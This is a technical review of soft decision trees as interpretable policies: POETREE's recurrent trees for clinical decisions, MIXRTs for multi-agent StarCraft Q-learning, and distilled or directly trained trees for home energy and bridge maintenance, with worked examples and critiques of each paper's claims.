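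With yes-or-no observations, history can change the tree's shape. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates "no" from "yes" equally well, so shifts within that range have no effect. A shift that takes the threshold below 0 or above 1 sends every patient the same way, and pruning removes the node. In the four-leaf example, if a patient last tested positive one visit ago, the drawn tree leads to treatment whatever the current test result. Three visits after the positive test, it leads to treatment only if the current test is positive. Each drawing is correct for its visit but doesn't show the rule about the last three tests.

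The fixed summaries allow a better answer than the one Pace and colleagues give. A tree with eight leaves can produce only eight summaries, so nine drawings, one for each summary and one for the first visit, would cover every possible history. Each drawing could have a label such as "for patients who were in leaf 3 last time", and the reader could look up how patients get to leaf 3. This wouldn't work for the simulated data, where the summary also depends on its previous value and the number of possible summaries can grow with every visit.

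### One patient's scans

The main example uses data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) on 1,625 patients, with a median of three visits each. The tree predicts whether the doctor orders an MRI scan. Its observations are a dementia rating (normal, questionable or severe) and the hippocampus volume from the previous scan (below average, average, above average, or no scan).

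Patient B starts with a questionable rating and a below-average volume. In the displayed tree, a low volume with a rating short of severe leads to another scan. At the next visit the tree has changed, and even an acceptable volume may lead to a scan if the rating changes. Patient B's volume stays low, so monitoring continues. At the last visit the rating becomes severe, which settles the diagnosis, so no further scans are needed. Patient A, who is healthy throughout, and Patient C, whose rating is severe from the start, get no more scans after their first results. Pace and colleagues point out that a published guideline also calls for investigating until the diagnosis is certain.

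Before pruning, one of Patient B's trees contained a branch for low volume followed by a branch for volume that isn't low, a path no patient can satisfy. The soft tree could use such a path because its nodes weighed several variables at once. The contradiction appeared only when each node was reduced to a single variable.

Pace and colleagues also used the tree to look for unusual decisions by doctors. At 8.4% of visits, it predicted a scan with 90% certainty but the doctor didn't order one. They suggest that these may be flaws in care, since the tree's probabilities are well calibrated, but at least some of them must reflect overconfident predictions. If predictions made with 90% certainty were right nine times out of ten, the tree would have to make them at 84% or more of visits to be wrong at 8.4% of all visits. Its overall accuracy would then be at least about 83%, but it was about 78%.

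### Predicting the next decision

Besides ADNI and the 1,000 simulated patients, Pace and colleagues used records of 4,222 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database. For these patients, the tree predicts antibiotic prescriptions from eight measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count. They scored the models mainly by AUROC, the same measure as Shamir's AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

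| Model | Clinicians' score out of 10 | ADNI scans | MIMIC antibiotics | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without memory | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | not reported |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

A recurrent network is a neural network that carries a summary from step to step. INTERPOLE is an earlier method that places patients on a map of possible diseases and divides the map into regions, one per action. Three other methods, two of which infer the doctors' goals, scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on ADNI.

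POETREE's row combines two models. The ADNI score of 0.62 comes from the soft tree with oblique splits, while the clinicians looked at a simplified drawing. With single-feature splits, the score falls to 0.59, the same as the recurrent network's. A tree trained from the start with one threshold per variable scored 0.56.

Accuracy shows where the loss comes from:

| Version of the tree | ADNI accuracy (%) | MIMIC accuracy (%) |
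|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 77.6 | 79.9 |
| Threshold adjusted with the true values of the dropped variables | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| Threshold adjusted with their predicted values | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Plain single-feature splits | 74.7 | 75.9 |

Putting the true values back into the threshold restores the original oblique split, so the second row shows the results for the soft tree with firm branches. On MIMIC, making the branches firm worsens the result by 2.1 points, and dropping variables worsens it by another 1.9. The predicted values, which come from the leaf reached at the previous visit, recover almost none of this loss.

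These differences look small partly because accuracy can be high here even when a model discriminates poorly. When Pace and colleagues pushed the weights towards single-feature splits during training, the soft and simplified trees both had an accuracy of 75% on ADNI. The paper presents this as a success, but the AUROC was 0.52, so the model could barely tell visits with scans from visits without them. Such a model can reach 75% accuracy only if one decision is much more common than the other.

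### Five clinicians

Pace and colleagues showed the models to five practising UK clinicians, who didn't know which one the researchers had developed. After a short presentation, the clinicians scored how well they could understand each model's decision-making process. All five ranked the models in the same order, with the tree without memory first and POETREE second. They said the flow chart resembled their own way of eliminating possibilities, and they liked the link from each leaf to the next visit's tree. They found the history summary hard to interpret, especially when its update was more complicated.

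The scores measure how understandable the trees seemed to the clinicians, who did not have to predict a decision or find an error. The recurrent network did badly at least partly because the clinicians saw its memory as rows of eight unlabelled numbers. POETREE's memory on ADNI is also eight unlabelled numbers, but the drawing does not show them. Pace and colleagues suggest that future versions could plot the memory on a map of possible diagnoses, which would give its regions clinical names.

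### Naming the history instead

Later researchers found that the networks and simple models in these comparisons could do much better. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023) reported 0.66 on ADNI for ordinary logistic regression, above POETREE's 0.62. On MIMIC, their recurrent network scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Pace and colleagues' network. Deuschel and colleagues took POETREE's scores from the original paper and used slightly different data, but such small differences are unlikely to explain the 0.15 gap between POETREE and the new network on MIMIC.

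POETREE's inputs may explain much of it. None of its eight measurements shows whether a patient is already receiving antibiotics, and the summary is computed from past observations, not the doctor's past actions. Deuschel and colleagues found that policies differed between patients mainly according to whether there had been an earlier prescription. ADNI avoids this problem because the previous scan's result also shows whether a scan was done.

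They also object that history in POETREE only shifts a node's bias and cannot change how much a measurement matters. This is true of a single node, but a tree can send patients with different histories down branches that test different measurements. Their own model uses a recurrent network to generate a new logistic regression for each patient at each visit. The regression's weights are easy to read, but in the main version the reader again can't see how the patient's history produced them.

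In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024), Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues tested a simpler approach, giving hard trees the patient's history as named variables, such as the previous treatment and how often the patient had received each drug. They compared these trees with POETREE's recurrent trees on ADNI and on treatment choices for rheumatoid arthritis, sepsis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

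| Model | ADNI | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent soft tree | 62.8 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 81.9 |
| Hard tree, current observations | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Hard tree, previous action only | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Hard tree, both plus totals over time | 65.0 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Recurrent neural network | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

On three of the four tasks, a tree given only the last treatment beat the recurrent tree. Matsson and colleagues say they gave the sequence models the full history, including earlier treatments, so missing information doesn't explain the result. The recurrent trees may have been poorly tuned, since they are hard to train reliably and every model was tried with only five random settings per data split. Even so, the hard trees with named history features performed nearly as well as the network on all four tasks, and a reader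 can directly understand a split such as "has taken methotrexate before".

The previous treatment predicts the next one so well because doctors usually continue it. Changes of treatment are the decisions most worth explaining, but a near-optimal tree for modelling them in arthritis needed around 30 leaves. Matsson and colleagues think a person could follow one patient's path through such a tree but might struggle to understand the whole policy.

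## Soft trees as value functions for a team of agents

POETREE's recurrent trees imitated doctors' past decisions. *MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2022) gave soft trees a similar memory but trained them by Q-learning to control teams of agents in simulated battles. The name is short for "mixing recurrent soft decision trees".

The trees performed about as well as neural networks on most tasks. But each agent's decision comes from dozens of trees, and the researchers left the trees out of their user study because there were too many features to explain.

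### Why an agent on a team needs memory

Most of the experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a collection of small battles in StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is an agent, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. An agent can see other units only within a distance of 9. Its observation includes each unit's distance, relative position and health, and these numbers all become 0 when the unit dies or moves out of sight.

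An agent that reads only zeros for an enemy therefore can't tell whether that enemy is dead or out of view. If the agent remembers that the enemy had almost no health left a moment ago, it can make a good guess. A tree without memory has to treat both cases the same way.

The other task, Spread, has as many landmarks as agents. Each agent should occupy a different landmark without bumping into other agents. Memory should matter less here, because every agent observes the relative positions of all the landmarks and all the other agents.

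### A tree that remembers one number

Liu and colleagues call their basic unit a recurrent tree cell. As in POETREE, each inner node computes its branch probability from the current observation o and the memory h from the previous time step. Each leaf stores a single number, θ. The tree's new memory is the average of these numbers, weighted by the path probabilities:

h_new = Σ P(leaf | o, h) · θ_leaf

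The tree then multiplies this number by a fixed weight for each action to get the Q-values:

Q(a) = v(a) · h_new

In POETREE, the most likely leaf supplied the new memory and the action. Here every leaf contributes to both.

Suppose a tree has one node and two leaves, with θ = 1 on the left and θ = −1 on the right. Its only observation, o, is 1 if an enemy is visible and 0 otherwise, and the node goes left with probability σ(6o + 4h − 3). The action weights are 2 for "advance", 1 for "hold" and −1 for "retreat".

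| Step | Enemy visible | Old memory | Probability of left | New memory | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 | advance |
| 2 | no | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 | advance |
| 3 | no | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.72 | retreat |

The agent observes the same thing in steps 2 and 3 but acts differently because its memory of the enemy fades. An agent that had never seen the enemy would retreat at once.

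This tree can never choose "hold", because "advance" has the highest Q-value when the memory is positive and "retreat" does when it is negative. Apart from ties, any single recurrent tree cell, however deep, can pick only two of the actions. Every leaf multiplies the same list of action weights, so the tree can scale these weights or reverse their order, but it can't otherwise change how the actions rank.

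### Many trees for each agent

Liu and colleagues therefore need several trees for each agent, although they justify this mainly by saying that one tree's predictions vary too much. The agent's Q-value for an action is the sum over its trees:

Q(a) = v₁(a) · h₁ + v₂(a) · h₂ + … + v_H(a) · h_H

where H is the number of trees. A second tree that gives "hold" a weight of 3 and the other actions 0 would make "hold" the best action in step 2 if its own memory were 0.5. The Q-values would be 0.6 for "advance", 1.8 for "hold" and −0.3 for "retreat".

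They describe this sum as a form of bagging, which usually trains each model on its own random sample of the data and then combines the predictions. But they train all the trees together, with one loss for the combined prediction. That loss doesn't require each tree to make sensible decisions, so one tree can be badly wrong as long as others correct it. Frosst and Hinton's loss, in contrast, pushed every leaf towards a decent answer of its own.

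The preprint's settings for *MIXRTs* list 32 trees of depth 3 for the agents. Each node receives the observation, the agent's previous action and the memory, which is now a list with one number from each tree. All agents on a team share the same trees, and an extra input identifies the agent. This input only adds a constant to the weighted sum at each node, so agents use the same weights for what they observe but have different thresholds.

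### From each agent's value to the team's value

The game gives one reward to the whole team, so Q-learning needs a value for the team's joint action. Five agents with 11 actions each have 161,051 joint actions. Several earlier methods avoid comparing all of these by learning a value for each agent and combining these into a team value. If the team value always rises when one agent's value rises, each agent can pick its own best action and the joint action will also be the best one. The five agents then compare only 55 values in total.

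The simplest such method, VDN (value decomposition networks), adds the agents' values. QMIX combines them with a neural network that never lowers the team value when an agent's value goes up. QPLEX also uses networks to combine them, but with a different structure. MIXRTs uses a weighted sum:

Q_team = W₁Q₁ + W₂Q₂ + … + W_nQ_n

A second group of soft trees, called mixing trees, computes a score for each agent from the agents' Q-values and the full state of the battle. The preprint lists 16 of these trees, also of depth 3. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Liu and colleagues treat an agent's weight as its contribution to the team.

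Q-learning updates all the trees by comparing Q_team with the reward plus the discounted team value at the next step. The mixing trees can use the full state only during training. After training, each agent chooses its actions from its own Q-values, without using the weights.

Liu and colleagues present a proof that each agent's best action is also best for the team. The proof keeps the weights fixed while the actions change, but in their equations the weights depend on the Q-values. Suppose agent 2's value is 10 and agent 1 can choose an action worth 1 or an action worth 2. With weights of 0.5 each, the better action raises the team value from 5.5 to 6. But if the better action also raises agent 1's weight to 0.7, the team value falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. So positive weights are not enough to guarantee that each agent's best action is best for the team. The trained model may still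 behave as intended if its weights hardly change with the Q-values, but the proof doesn't show that they hardly change.

### Results on Spread and StarCraft II

Liu and colleagues trained every method eight times with different random seeds. On StarCraft, they paused every 5,000 time steps to play 32 test battles. They present the main comparison as curves of the median result:

| Task | How MIXRTs did |
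|---|---|
| Spread, 3 agents | covered about 95% of landmarks, like every method except QPLEX |
| Spread, 4 and 5 agents | settled at 80% to 90%, while the other methods fluctuated |
| StarCraft, easy maps with identical units | slightly ahead of the others early in training |
| StarCraft, easy map with two unit types | close to QMIX and QPLEX, slightly above VDN |
| StarCraft, hard and super-hard maps | close to the best network, and ahead of it on one map |

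The hard maps are more informative about what a tree can express, because all the better methods learn the easy ones. On 6h_vs_8z, the map where MIXRTs came out ahead, the agents' six units face eight enemies. But MIXRTs did not necessarily win most of its battles there. Liu and colleagues claim only that their method finds "workable strategies" on the two super-hard maps. Also, the newest neural-network baseline was from 2021, four years before the final paper.

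They also tested whether the mixing trees were responsible for the good results, by pairing different ways of computing an agent's values with different ways of combining them. They conclude that the mixing trees worked better than the combining methods from VDN and QTRAN, another earlier method that did badly on the StarCraft maps, but they don't claim the same advantage over QMIX.

MIXRTs beat the simpler trees by a wider margin. Liu and colleagues trained ordinary soft trees, cascading trees and recurrent tree cells by independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The recurrent cells did much better than the other two, and adding the mixing trees improved the results further.

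This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of memory, because the recurrent cells also had an ensemble of trees, which Liu and colleagues credit for the cells' steadier results. The ordinary soft trees may also have been limited by their leaves. As the paper describes them, the leaves pass the action values through a softmax, so the values at each leaf are positive and add up to 1. A soft tree's output can't fall outside the range of its leaf values, so such a tree could never predict a future reward above 1, while the maximum total reward in these battles is about 20. If Liu and colleagues used these leaves unchanged, the trees couldn't have learned correct Q-values at any depth.

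### Parameters, depth and the number of trees

With trees of depth 3, MIXRTs had at least 49% fewer parameters than QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX. VDN is smaller than those three because it has no network for combining the agents' values. By the counts in the preprint, VDN was also smaller than MIXRTs on six of the eight StarCraft maps. On those maps, removing QMIX's mixing network would therefore save more parameters than replacing the whole model with trees.

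Liu and colleagues write that the number of parameters grows linearly with depth, but increasing the depth from 3 to 4 raises the number of inner nodes from 7 to 15 per tree, or from 224 to 480 across 32 trees.

Teams won more often with deeper trees, both for the agents and for the mixing. Models with few trees were unstable, while those with 32 to 64 usually learned quickly and performed better. This fits the limit on a single cell, since a small ensemble has few ways to reorder a long list of actions. Liu and colleagues chose depth 3 as a compromise and argue that combining shallow trees loses only a "minimal degree of interpretability".

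### What the diagrams show

The paper shows a depth-3 tree from the map 3m, on which three marines fight three others. Each node is a strip of coloured cells, with red for positive weights, blue for negative ones and stronger colours for larger ones. The strip covers the observation and then the memory. Liu and colleagues divided every observed feature by its maximum value, so these weights are easier to compare than those on the Mario heat maps.

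In one node that the paper explains in detail, the three strongest weights apply to a feature of enemy 2's position relative to the agent, whether that enemy is visible, and a health value. When these push the decision to the left, the leaf favours attacking the enemy, and otherwise it favours moving west. The paper describes this as sensible because attacking is more worthwhile when a unit is likely to survive.

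But this node belongs to only one of many trees. Suppose 20 trees each score attacking 0.1 higher than retreating, and the other 12 each score retreating 0.2 higher than attacking. The totals are 2.0 in favour of attacking and 2.4 in favour of retreating, so the agent retreats, although most of the trees score attacking higher. Anyone who looked at just one of those 20 trees would find a clear explanation for attacking, even though the agent retreated.

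A second display follows one observation through the tree and shows the branch probabilities and the mixture of actions at each level. The highlighted path can be misleading here too. If the most likely leaf has a probability of 0.6 and stores 1, while the others average −2, the tree's output is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Because the sign has changed, the tree ranks all the actions in the opposite order from its most likely leaf.

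The sum does allow one exact explanation that the paper doesn't use. The gap between two actions is

Q(a) − Q(b) = Σ h_k · [v_k(a) − v_k(b)]

so a reader could work out how much each tree contributed to choosing a over b, and then examine only the trees that mattered most. If three of the 32 trees usually decided between attack and retreat, this would make the model much easier to understand. If the contributions were spread evenly, it wouldn't help.

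### Feature importance during a battle

To summarise the trees, Liu and colleagues score each observed feature by adding up its weights at the nodes, with each weight multiplied by the probability of reaching that node:

importance = Σ P(node | o, h) · w_node

They plot these scores over a battle. On 8m, which has eight marines on each side, the scores for an enemy's distance and relative position fall after that enemy dies. They take this as evidence that the trees have learned which features matter. The weights never change, so the scores can fall only because the agent's probabilities of reaching each node have changed.

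The score also leaves out the feature's value. A dead unit's health is 0, so it adds nothing to any node's sum, yet Liu and colleagues report a negative importance for it. Multiplying the score by the feature's value would correctly give zero. Like the path scores in *CDT*, the importance score can change even when the policy doesn't.

*MIXRTs* tested the scores by setting some features to zero during play. Removing the highest-scoring features quickly reduced the win rate, eventually to zero, while removing the lowest-scoring ones generally had little effect. This is good evidence that the scores contain some information about which features the agents use. But in the preprint, removing the lowest-scoring features also made the win rate collapse on 5m_vs_6m, where five marines face six.

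Zero is also a meaningful value in this game. If a visible enemy's distance is set to 0, the enemy appears to be standing on top of the agent. Some of the damage may therefore come from false information rather than missing information. Replacing a feature with its value from another moment in the battle would reduce this problem.

Liu and colleagues call the importance scores stable because they found recognisable patterns over 32 battles. For example, health tended to score higher when a unit was attacking than when it was moving, which they attribute to attacking units often being under attack themselves. But this measures how one trained model varies between battles, not whether a second training run would produce similar trees, the problem that Ding and colleagues found with copied trees. Liu and colleagues could have checked this with their eight training runs, but they used them only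 to compare performance.

### What an agent's weight means

On the map 2s3z, the team has two long-range units called Stalkers and three close-range fighters called Zealots. Ten steps into one battle, Zealots 0 and 2 are fighting and have weights of 0.233 and 0.226, while Zealot 1 lags behind and has a weight of 0.163. An equal share would be 0.2. When Zealot 2 dies, its weight drops to the lowest on the team and the others rise. By step 34, Zealots 0 and 1 are fighting and have higher weights.

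On MMM2, a larger map with several unit types, the team's only healer has the highest weight early in the battle. It retreats when attacked, and other units move in front to protect it. Marauders, which do more damage, have higher weights than marines. On 8m, where all units are the same, the weights are nearly equal.

These patterns are plausible, and the change after Zealot 2's death is hard to dismiss. The equal weights on 8m are weaker evidence, because a mixing method that had learned nothing about the agents' roles would also weight the agents almost equally.

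Even when the weights match what happens on screen, calling them contributions is questionable. The weights add up to 1, so the team value is a weighted average of the agents' values, and each weight measures how much the team value relies on that agent's estimate. Suppose one agent's value is 18 and another's is 10. With equal weights the team value is 14, and shifting weight to the second agent lowers it. The mixing trees could therefore give the second agent a high weight because its lower estimate is more accurate, even if that agent is doing little to help.

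A better test would be to disable one agent at a time and measure how much the win rate falls. If it fell most when the agents with the highest weights were disabled, the weights' name would be justified. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

A weighted sum also has trouble when the value of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. Suppose an attack by both agents is worth 10, an attack by only one is worth −5, and no attack is worth 0. With fixed weights, the first agent's decision to attack must add the same amount whatever the second agent does. Here it should add 10 − (−5) = 15 if the other attacks and −5 if it doesn't. The model's weights can change with the Q-values, which makes it somewhat more flexible but also undermines the proof.

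Later work by two of the same researchers addresses this limit. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) proposes a way to represent interactions among any number of agents without the usual combinatorial explosion. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani et al., 2025) keeps decision trees and coordinates the agents' training according to the team's expected performance.

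### Twenty people rate the weights

In the user study, Liu and colleagues showed 20 participants key frames from StarCraft battles along with the agents' weights. MIXRTs, VDN and QMIX each supplied 22 frames, and participants didn't know which method the weights came from. They judged whether the weights were reasonable and rated their helpfulness from 1 (misleading) to 5 (exceptionally helpful).

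MIXRTs received an average rating of 4.05, compared with 3.26 for VDN and 3.00 for QMIX, and participants spent the least time on its frames. The differences in ratings were highly significant in the paper's analysis, but it seems to treat the 60 average ratings as if they came from 60 different people. The test should have accounted for each participant rating all three methods, though the gaps are large enough that the ranking would probably hold.

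The comparison was less even than it looks because VDN adds the agents' values, so all its weights are 1, and QMIX combines them in a way that has no single set of linear weights. If participants saw equal weights for VDN, they should have given it a 2, the score the instructions assigned to uninformative weights. They gave it 3.26, so they may have scored generously.

Participants were also judging whether the weights matched their own impression of the battle. A program that gave the highest weight to whichever unit was fighting would probably score well, even if its weights had no connection to the agents' decisions. No participant saw a tree. The results therefore provide no evidence that people can understand why an agent attacked or retreated, which the trees are supposed to explain.

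### How readable the model is

The trees in MIXRTs are the policy itself, not an imitation of another model, so a complete explanation of one decision would be exact, but very long. The 32 agent trees have 224 inner nodes in total, and every node contributes to the result because each tree averages over all its leaves. On 3m, with about 30 observed features, these nodes contain roughly 6,700 weights for the observation alone. Following only the most likely path in each tree would still take 96 weighted sums and might lead to the wrong action.

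The memory adds 32 unnamed inputs at every node. To explain why one of them is high, a reader would have to go back to the previous step, where it came from another average over eight leaves. That average depended on all 32 memory values from the step before. After ten steps, the explanation could involve the whole battle so far. Matsson and colleagues avoided this problem in medicine by using named history features, and a StarCraft agent could similarly receive "enemy 2's health when last seen" as an ordinary input.

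Liu and colleagues don't convert their trees to single-feature splits. They regard using all features at each node as an advantage because it allows shallower trees. Keeping the trees unconverted avoids the losses that discretisation caused in earlier studies, but leaves people no simpler version to read. The model may still be easier to study than a neural network of similar size, since its tree contributions add up exactly and its branches can be listed. Liu and colleagues have not shown that these properties help people predict what an agent will do.

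### Q-learning after the earlier warning

MIXRTs uses Q-learning throughout and matches neural networks on difficult tasks, so Silva and colleagues' advice against training soft trees by Q-learning doesn't hold as a general rule. They gave that advice because, on a chain of four states, the updates could leave a threshold in the wrong place.

The chain and MIXRTs have little in common. The chain used one tree with one threshold and fixed leaves, so if the threshold stopped moving, nothing else could correct the mistake. In MIXRTs, training also adjusts the leaves and action weights, and 223 other agent nodes can compensate for one that is stuck. Liu and colleagues calculate the learning target with a second copy of the model that they update only every 200 episodes, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. They train on random batches of stored experience, so a few consecutive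 states don't dominate the learning.

Some of the false stopping points on the chain may have come from giving end states a future reward. The learning-target formula in MIXRTs also has no exception for end states, but papers often omit this detail even when the program includes it.

Liu and colleagues didn't train the same trees with a policy gradient, which might have worked better still. The poor results of the ordinary soft trees don't rule this out, because those trees also lacked memory, an ensemble and any way to share credit for the team's reward.

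## Controlling home heating and maintaining bridges

Three engineering studies convert the trained soft tree into a simpler, hard tree that a person could follow by hand, which Liu and colleagues did not do. The tree in the first study controls a home battery, the one in the second controls a heat pump, and the one in the third determines when to repair steel bridges.

### A home battery run by three tests

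Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024), in *Distill2Explain*, simulated a Belgian house with solar panels and a 10 kWh battery. Every hour the controller charges or discharges the battery at full or half power, or leaves it idle. Its inputs include the electricity price, the battery's charge, the household's demand and the solar output. Its goal is to minimise the day's bill, which covers both energy and peak power. The house sells electricity for only a quarter of the purchase price, so storing solar power for later usually saves money.

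The researchers trained a DQN with about 4,800 parameters, then trained soft trees of depth 2 and 3 to imitate it. To create the training targets, they divided the network's Q-values, which here estimate costs, by a temperature of 0.03 and converted them to probabilities with a softmax that favours lower-cost actions. The low temperature matters because one hour's choice may change the expected cost very little. If two actions have estimated costs of 3.00 and 3.15, a temperature of 1 gives the lower-cost action a probability of only 54%, while a temperature of 0.03 gives it 99%, which provides a stronger training signal for telling the actions apart.

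Discretising the trained trees to single-feature splits shrank a depth-2 tree from 38 numbers to 10. The discretised tree has a variable and a threshold at each of its three nodes and one action at each of its four leaves.

The trees' average daily cost was about 5% higher than the network's and 20% to 25% lower than a rule-based controller's. The trees were used in their discretised form, so the 5% includes the losses from both copying the network and discretisation. Gokhale and colleagues give no costs for the soft versions, so it isn't clear which step raised the cost more.

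The rule-based controller was an easy baseline to beat. Like the controllers sold with home batteries, it is designed to use as much of the house's own solar power as possible, and its formula doesn't include the electricity price. A controller that also charged the battery when electricity was cheap and discharged it when electricity was expensive would have been a better test of whether the trees had learned anything difficult.

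One of the displayed depth-2 trees, trained with real electricity prices, charges the battery only when solar output is above 0.47 and demand is below 0.37, both in rescaled units. This rule is easy to understand, since the house probably has power to spare then. A reader can also spot a drawback without running the simulation. The controller never charges from the grid at night, however cheap electricity gets, because there is no solar output then.

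Different training runs gave different rules and costs. Gokhale and colleagues trained each kind of tree five times. With an artificial tariff that alternated between high and low prices, three runs at each depth did well and the other two did noticeably worse. A depth-2 tree trained with real prices performed well but based its decisions on the time of day. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that it relied on the correlation between time, price and sunshine. If so, the rule could fail if the electricity supplier changed which hours were cheap, whereas a rule based on price could still work.

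Gokhale and colleagues also plotted the actions of the network and the trees on the same grid of states, for a simpler house without solar panels. The trees' actions form a few plain blocks. The network sometimes discharges a nearly full battery when electricity is cheap, which they consider hard for even an expert to understand. They take this as evidence that the trees are easier to explain. But the trees are simpler partly because they don't copy this behaviour, so they can't be used to explain it. Some of this behaviour may also be irrelevant, because the grid covers a range of prices and the tariff in this experiment had only two.

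### The same battery without a network to copy

If the tree is going to run the battery, it doesn't need to resemble a network at all. Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees*, trained soft trees on the same task with a version of DDPG, a method that trains a policy and a value function together. A neural network estimates the cost Q(x, u) of taking action u in state x. Training then adjusts the tree's action probabilities to reduce the expected cost:

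expected cost = Σ π(u | x) · Q(x, u)

The table gives the mean daily cost over five training runs.

| Controller | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | €4.70 |
| Neural network | €3.34 |
| Tree, depth 2 | €3.47 |
| Tree, depth 3 | €3.02 |

The depth-3 tree was almost 10% cheaper to run than the network. The difference probably has more to do with how the network was trained than with trees, because a reasonably large network can approximate any policy that a tree with seven nodes can express. Training the trees was also unreliable, and some runs produced clearly worse policies.

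Some of the trained trees contained useless nodes, a significant waste when a tree has only three. In one tree, a node tests the same variable as its parent, with a threshold that makes one leaf unreachable. For example, if the parent's test has already shown that the price is above 0.6, testing whether it is above 0.4 adds no information.

### Growing a heat-pump tree where it disagrees

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) tried to fix two faults they found in earlier copied trees. A full tree doubles in size with every extra level, even if only one branch needs more detail. Training can also be unstable because all the nodes change at once. When the root's split moves, the nodes below it start receiving different states from the ones they had adapted to. Daikin, which makes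 heat pumps, funded the work.

Their method grows the tree one node at a time. It trains the root on all the recorded states and divides these states between the root's two branches. It then measures how far each leaf's action probabilities are from the network's:

gap = Σ Q_leaf(a) · log[Q_leaf(a) / Q_network(a)]

Here Q_leaf and Q_network are probabilities, not Q-values. The leaf with the largest gap becomes a new decision node, trained only on the states that reach it. The earlier nodes stay fixed, and the process repeats until the tree has a preset number of nodes.

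Suppose a leaf receives two kinds of state equally often. In one, the network gives "full power" a probability of 0.9 and "off" 0.1, and in the other it does the reverse. The leaf can store only one set of probabilities, and the best compromise is 0.5 for each action, which leaves a gap of 0.51 in every state. At another leaf, the network gives the same probabilities in every state, so the leaf can match them exactly and its gap is zero. The method splits only the first leaf.

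The paper's formula sums the gap over the training examples, which favours splitting leaves that many states reach. A leaf with 1,000 states and a gap of 0.1 in each has a total of 100, while a leaf with 50 states and a gap of 0.5 in each has a total of 25. The method would split the first, so the tree might remain crude in rare conditions such as an unusually cold night.

Fixing the upper nodes makes training steadier but prevents later training from correcting a bad early split. Pace and colleagues retrained their whole tree after growing it, which allows such corrections but could bring back the instability.

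Discretisation may cause another problem. Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe this step, which keeps only the largest weight at each node, as following training. If they discretised the nodes only once the tree was complete, the hard upper nodes could send the lower nodes different states from those they had been trained on. Discretising each node before training the ones below it would let the lower nodes adapt to its errors.

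The heating experiment used BOPTEST, a building simulation. The controller's inputs are the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable indoor temperature at that time. It chooses one of five power levels for the heat pump. A DQN and the trees were trained on two months of data and tested on 14 other days. The trees had 3, 7, 15 or 31 decision nodes, enough for full trees of depths 2 to 5.

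With enough nodes, the asymmetric trees' average reward was closer to the network's than that of full trees of the same size. They also needed fewer nodes than full trees to approach the network's performance. The published results are box plots of the daily reward, which combines comfort and cost:

reward = −(added discomfort + 100 × electricity cost)

Van Puyvelde and colleagues don't report comfort and energy use separately, so their results don't show whether a tree kept the house as warm as the network did. A controller could cut the electricity cost by 0.05 and add 5 units of discomfort, which the people in the house would notice, without changing its reward.

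They assume that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret. This is reasonable for someone studying the whole policy, but less so for someone following one decision. A full tree with seven nodes always takes three tests, while an asymmetric tree with seven nodes might take one test for one decision and seven for another. They also infer the method's stability from its design and the rewards. They don't compare the rules that repeated training runs produce, so a second run could still produce a different explanation for the homeowner.

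### A bridge policy with 1,023 decision nodes

Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, trained a soft tree directly with PPO. Their task comes from a change in American bridge inspections. Inspectors now record what proportion of each element, such as the steel girders, is in each of four conditions, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), instead of giving a major component one overall grade. The agent therefore receives four proportions, s₁ to s₄, which add up to 1.

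Every year, the agent chooses one of five actions for the girders. For each foot of girder, doing nothing costs 0 units, maintenance 10, repair 100, rehabilitation 1,000 and replacement 2,000. The simulation also adds a cost for the risk of failure, which it assumes is about 1 unit a year for a girder in condition 1 and 621 for one in condition 4. The agent tries to minimise the total cost over 200 years, with later costs discounted by 3% a year. Each simulated bridge starts in a random condition, drawn from a distribution that Moayyedi and Yang fitted to inspection data from 222 bridges in Oregon.

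The soft tree has ten levels of decision nodes (1,023 in total) and 9,216 parameters, while the neural network it was compared with has 4,745 parameters. The researchers deliberately made the tree larger because they expected to remove much of it later.

### Freezing without dropping variables

Moayyedi and Yang call their conversion "freezing". A soft node computes σ((w·x + b) / T), where the temperature T equals 1/β. A frozen node uses the same weights and bias but checks only whether w·x + b is greater than 0. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. This produces a hard tree with oblique splits, in which each node keeps all its variables.

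Freezing can still change the policy, as sharpening did in the four-leaf cart-pole example. Moayyedi and Yang therefore lower the temperature gradually during training, from 1 to 0.01, so that the weights can adapt as the branches become firmer. By the end of training, most inputs go almost entirely down one path, so freezing changes the policy little.

They tested this on an artificial classification task with two inputs and four classes, using soft trees with 63 decision nodes:

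| Temperature during training | Soft tree accuracy (%) | Frozen tree accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 90.35 | 83.10 |
| 0.01 throughout | 77.55 | 76.05 |
| Falls from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70 | 80.65 |
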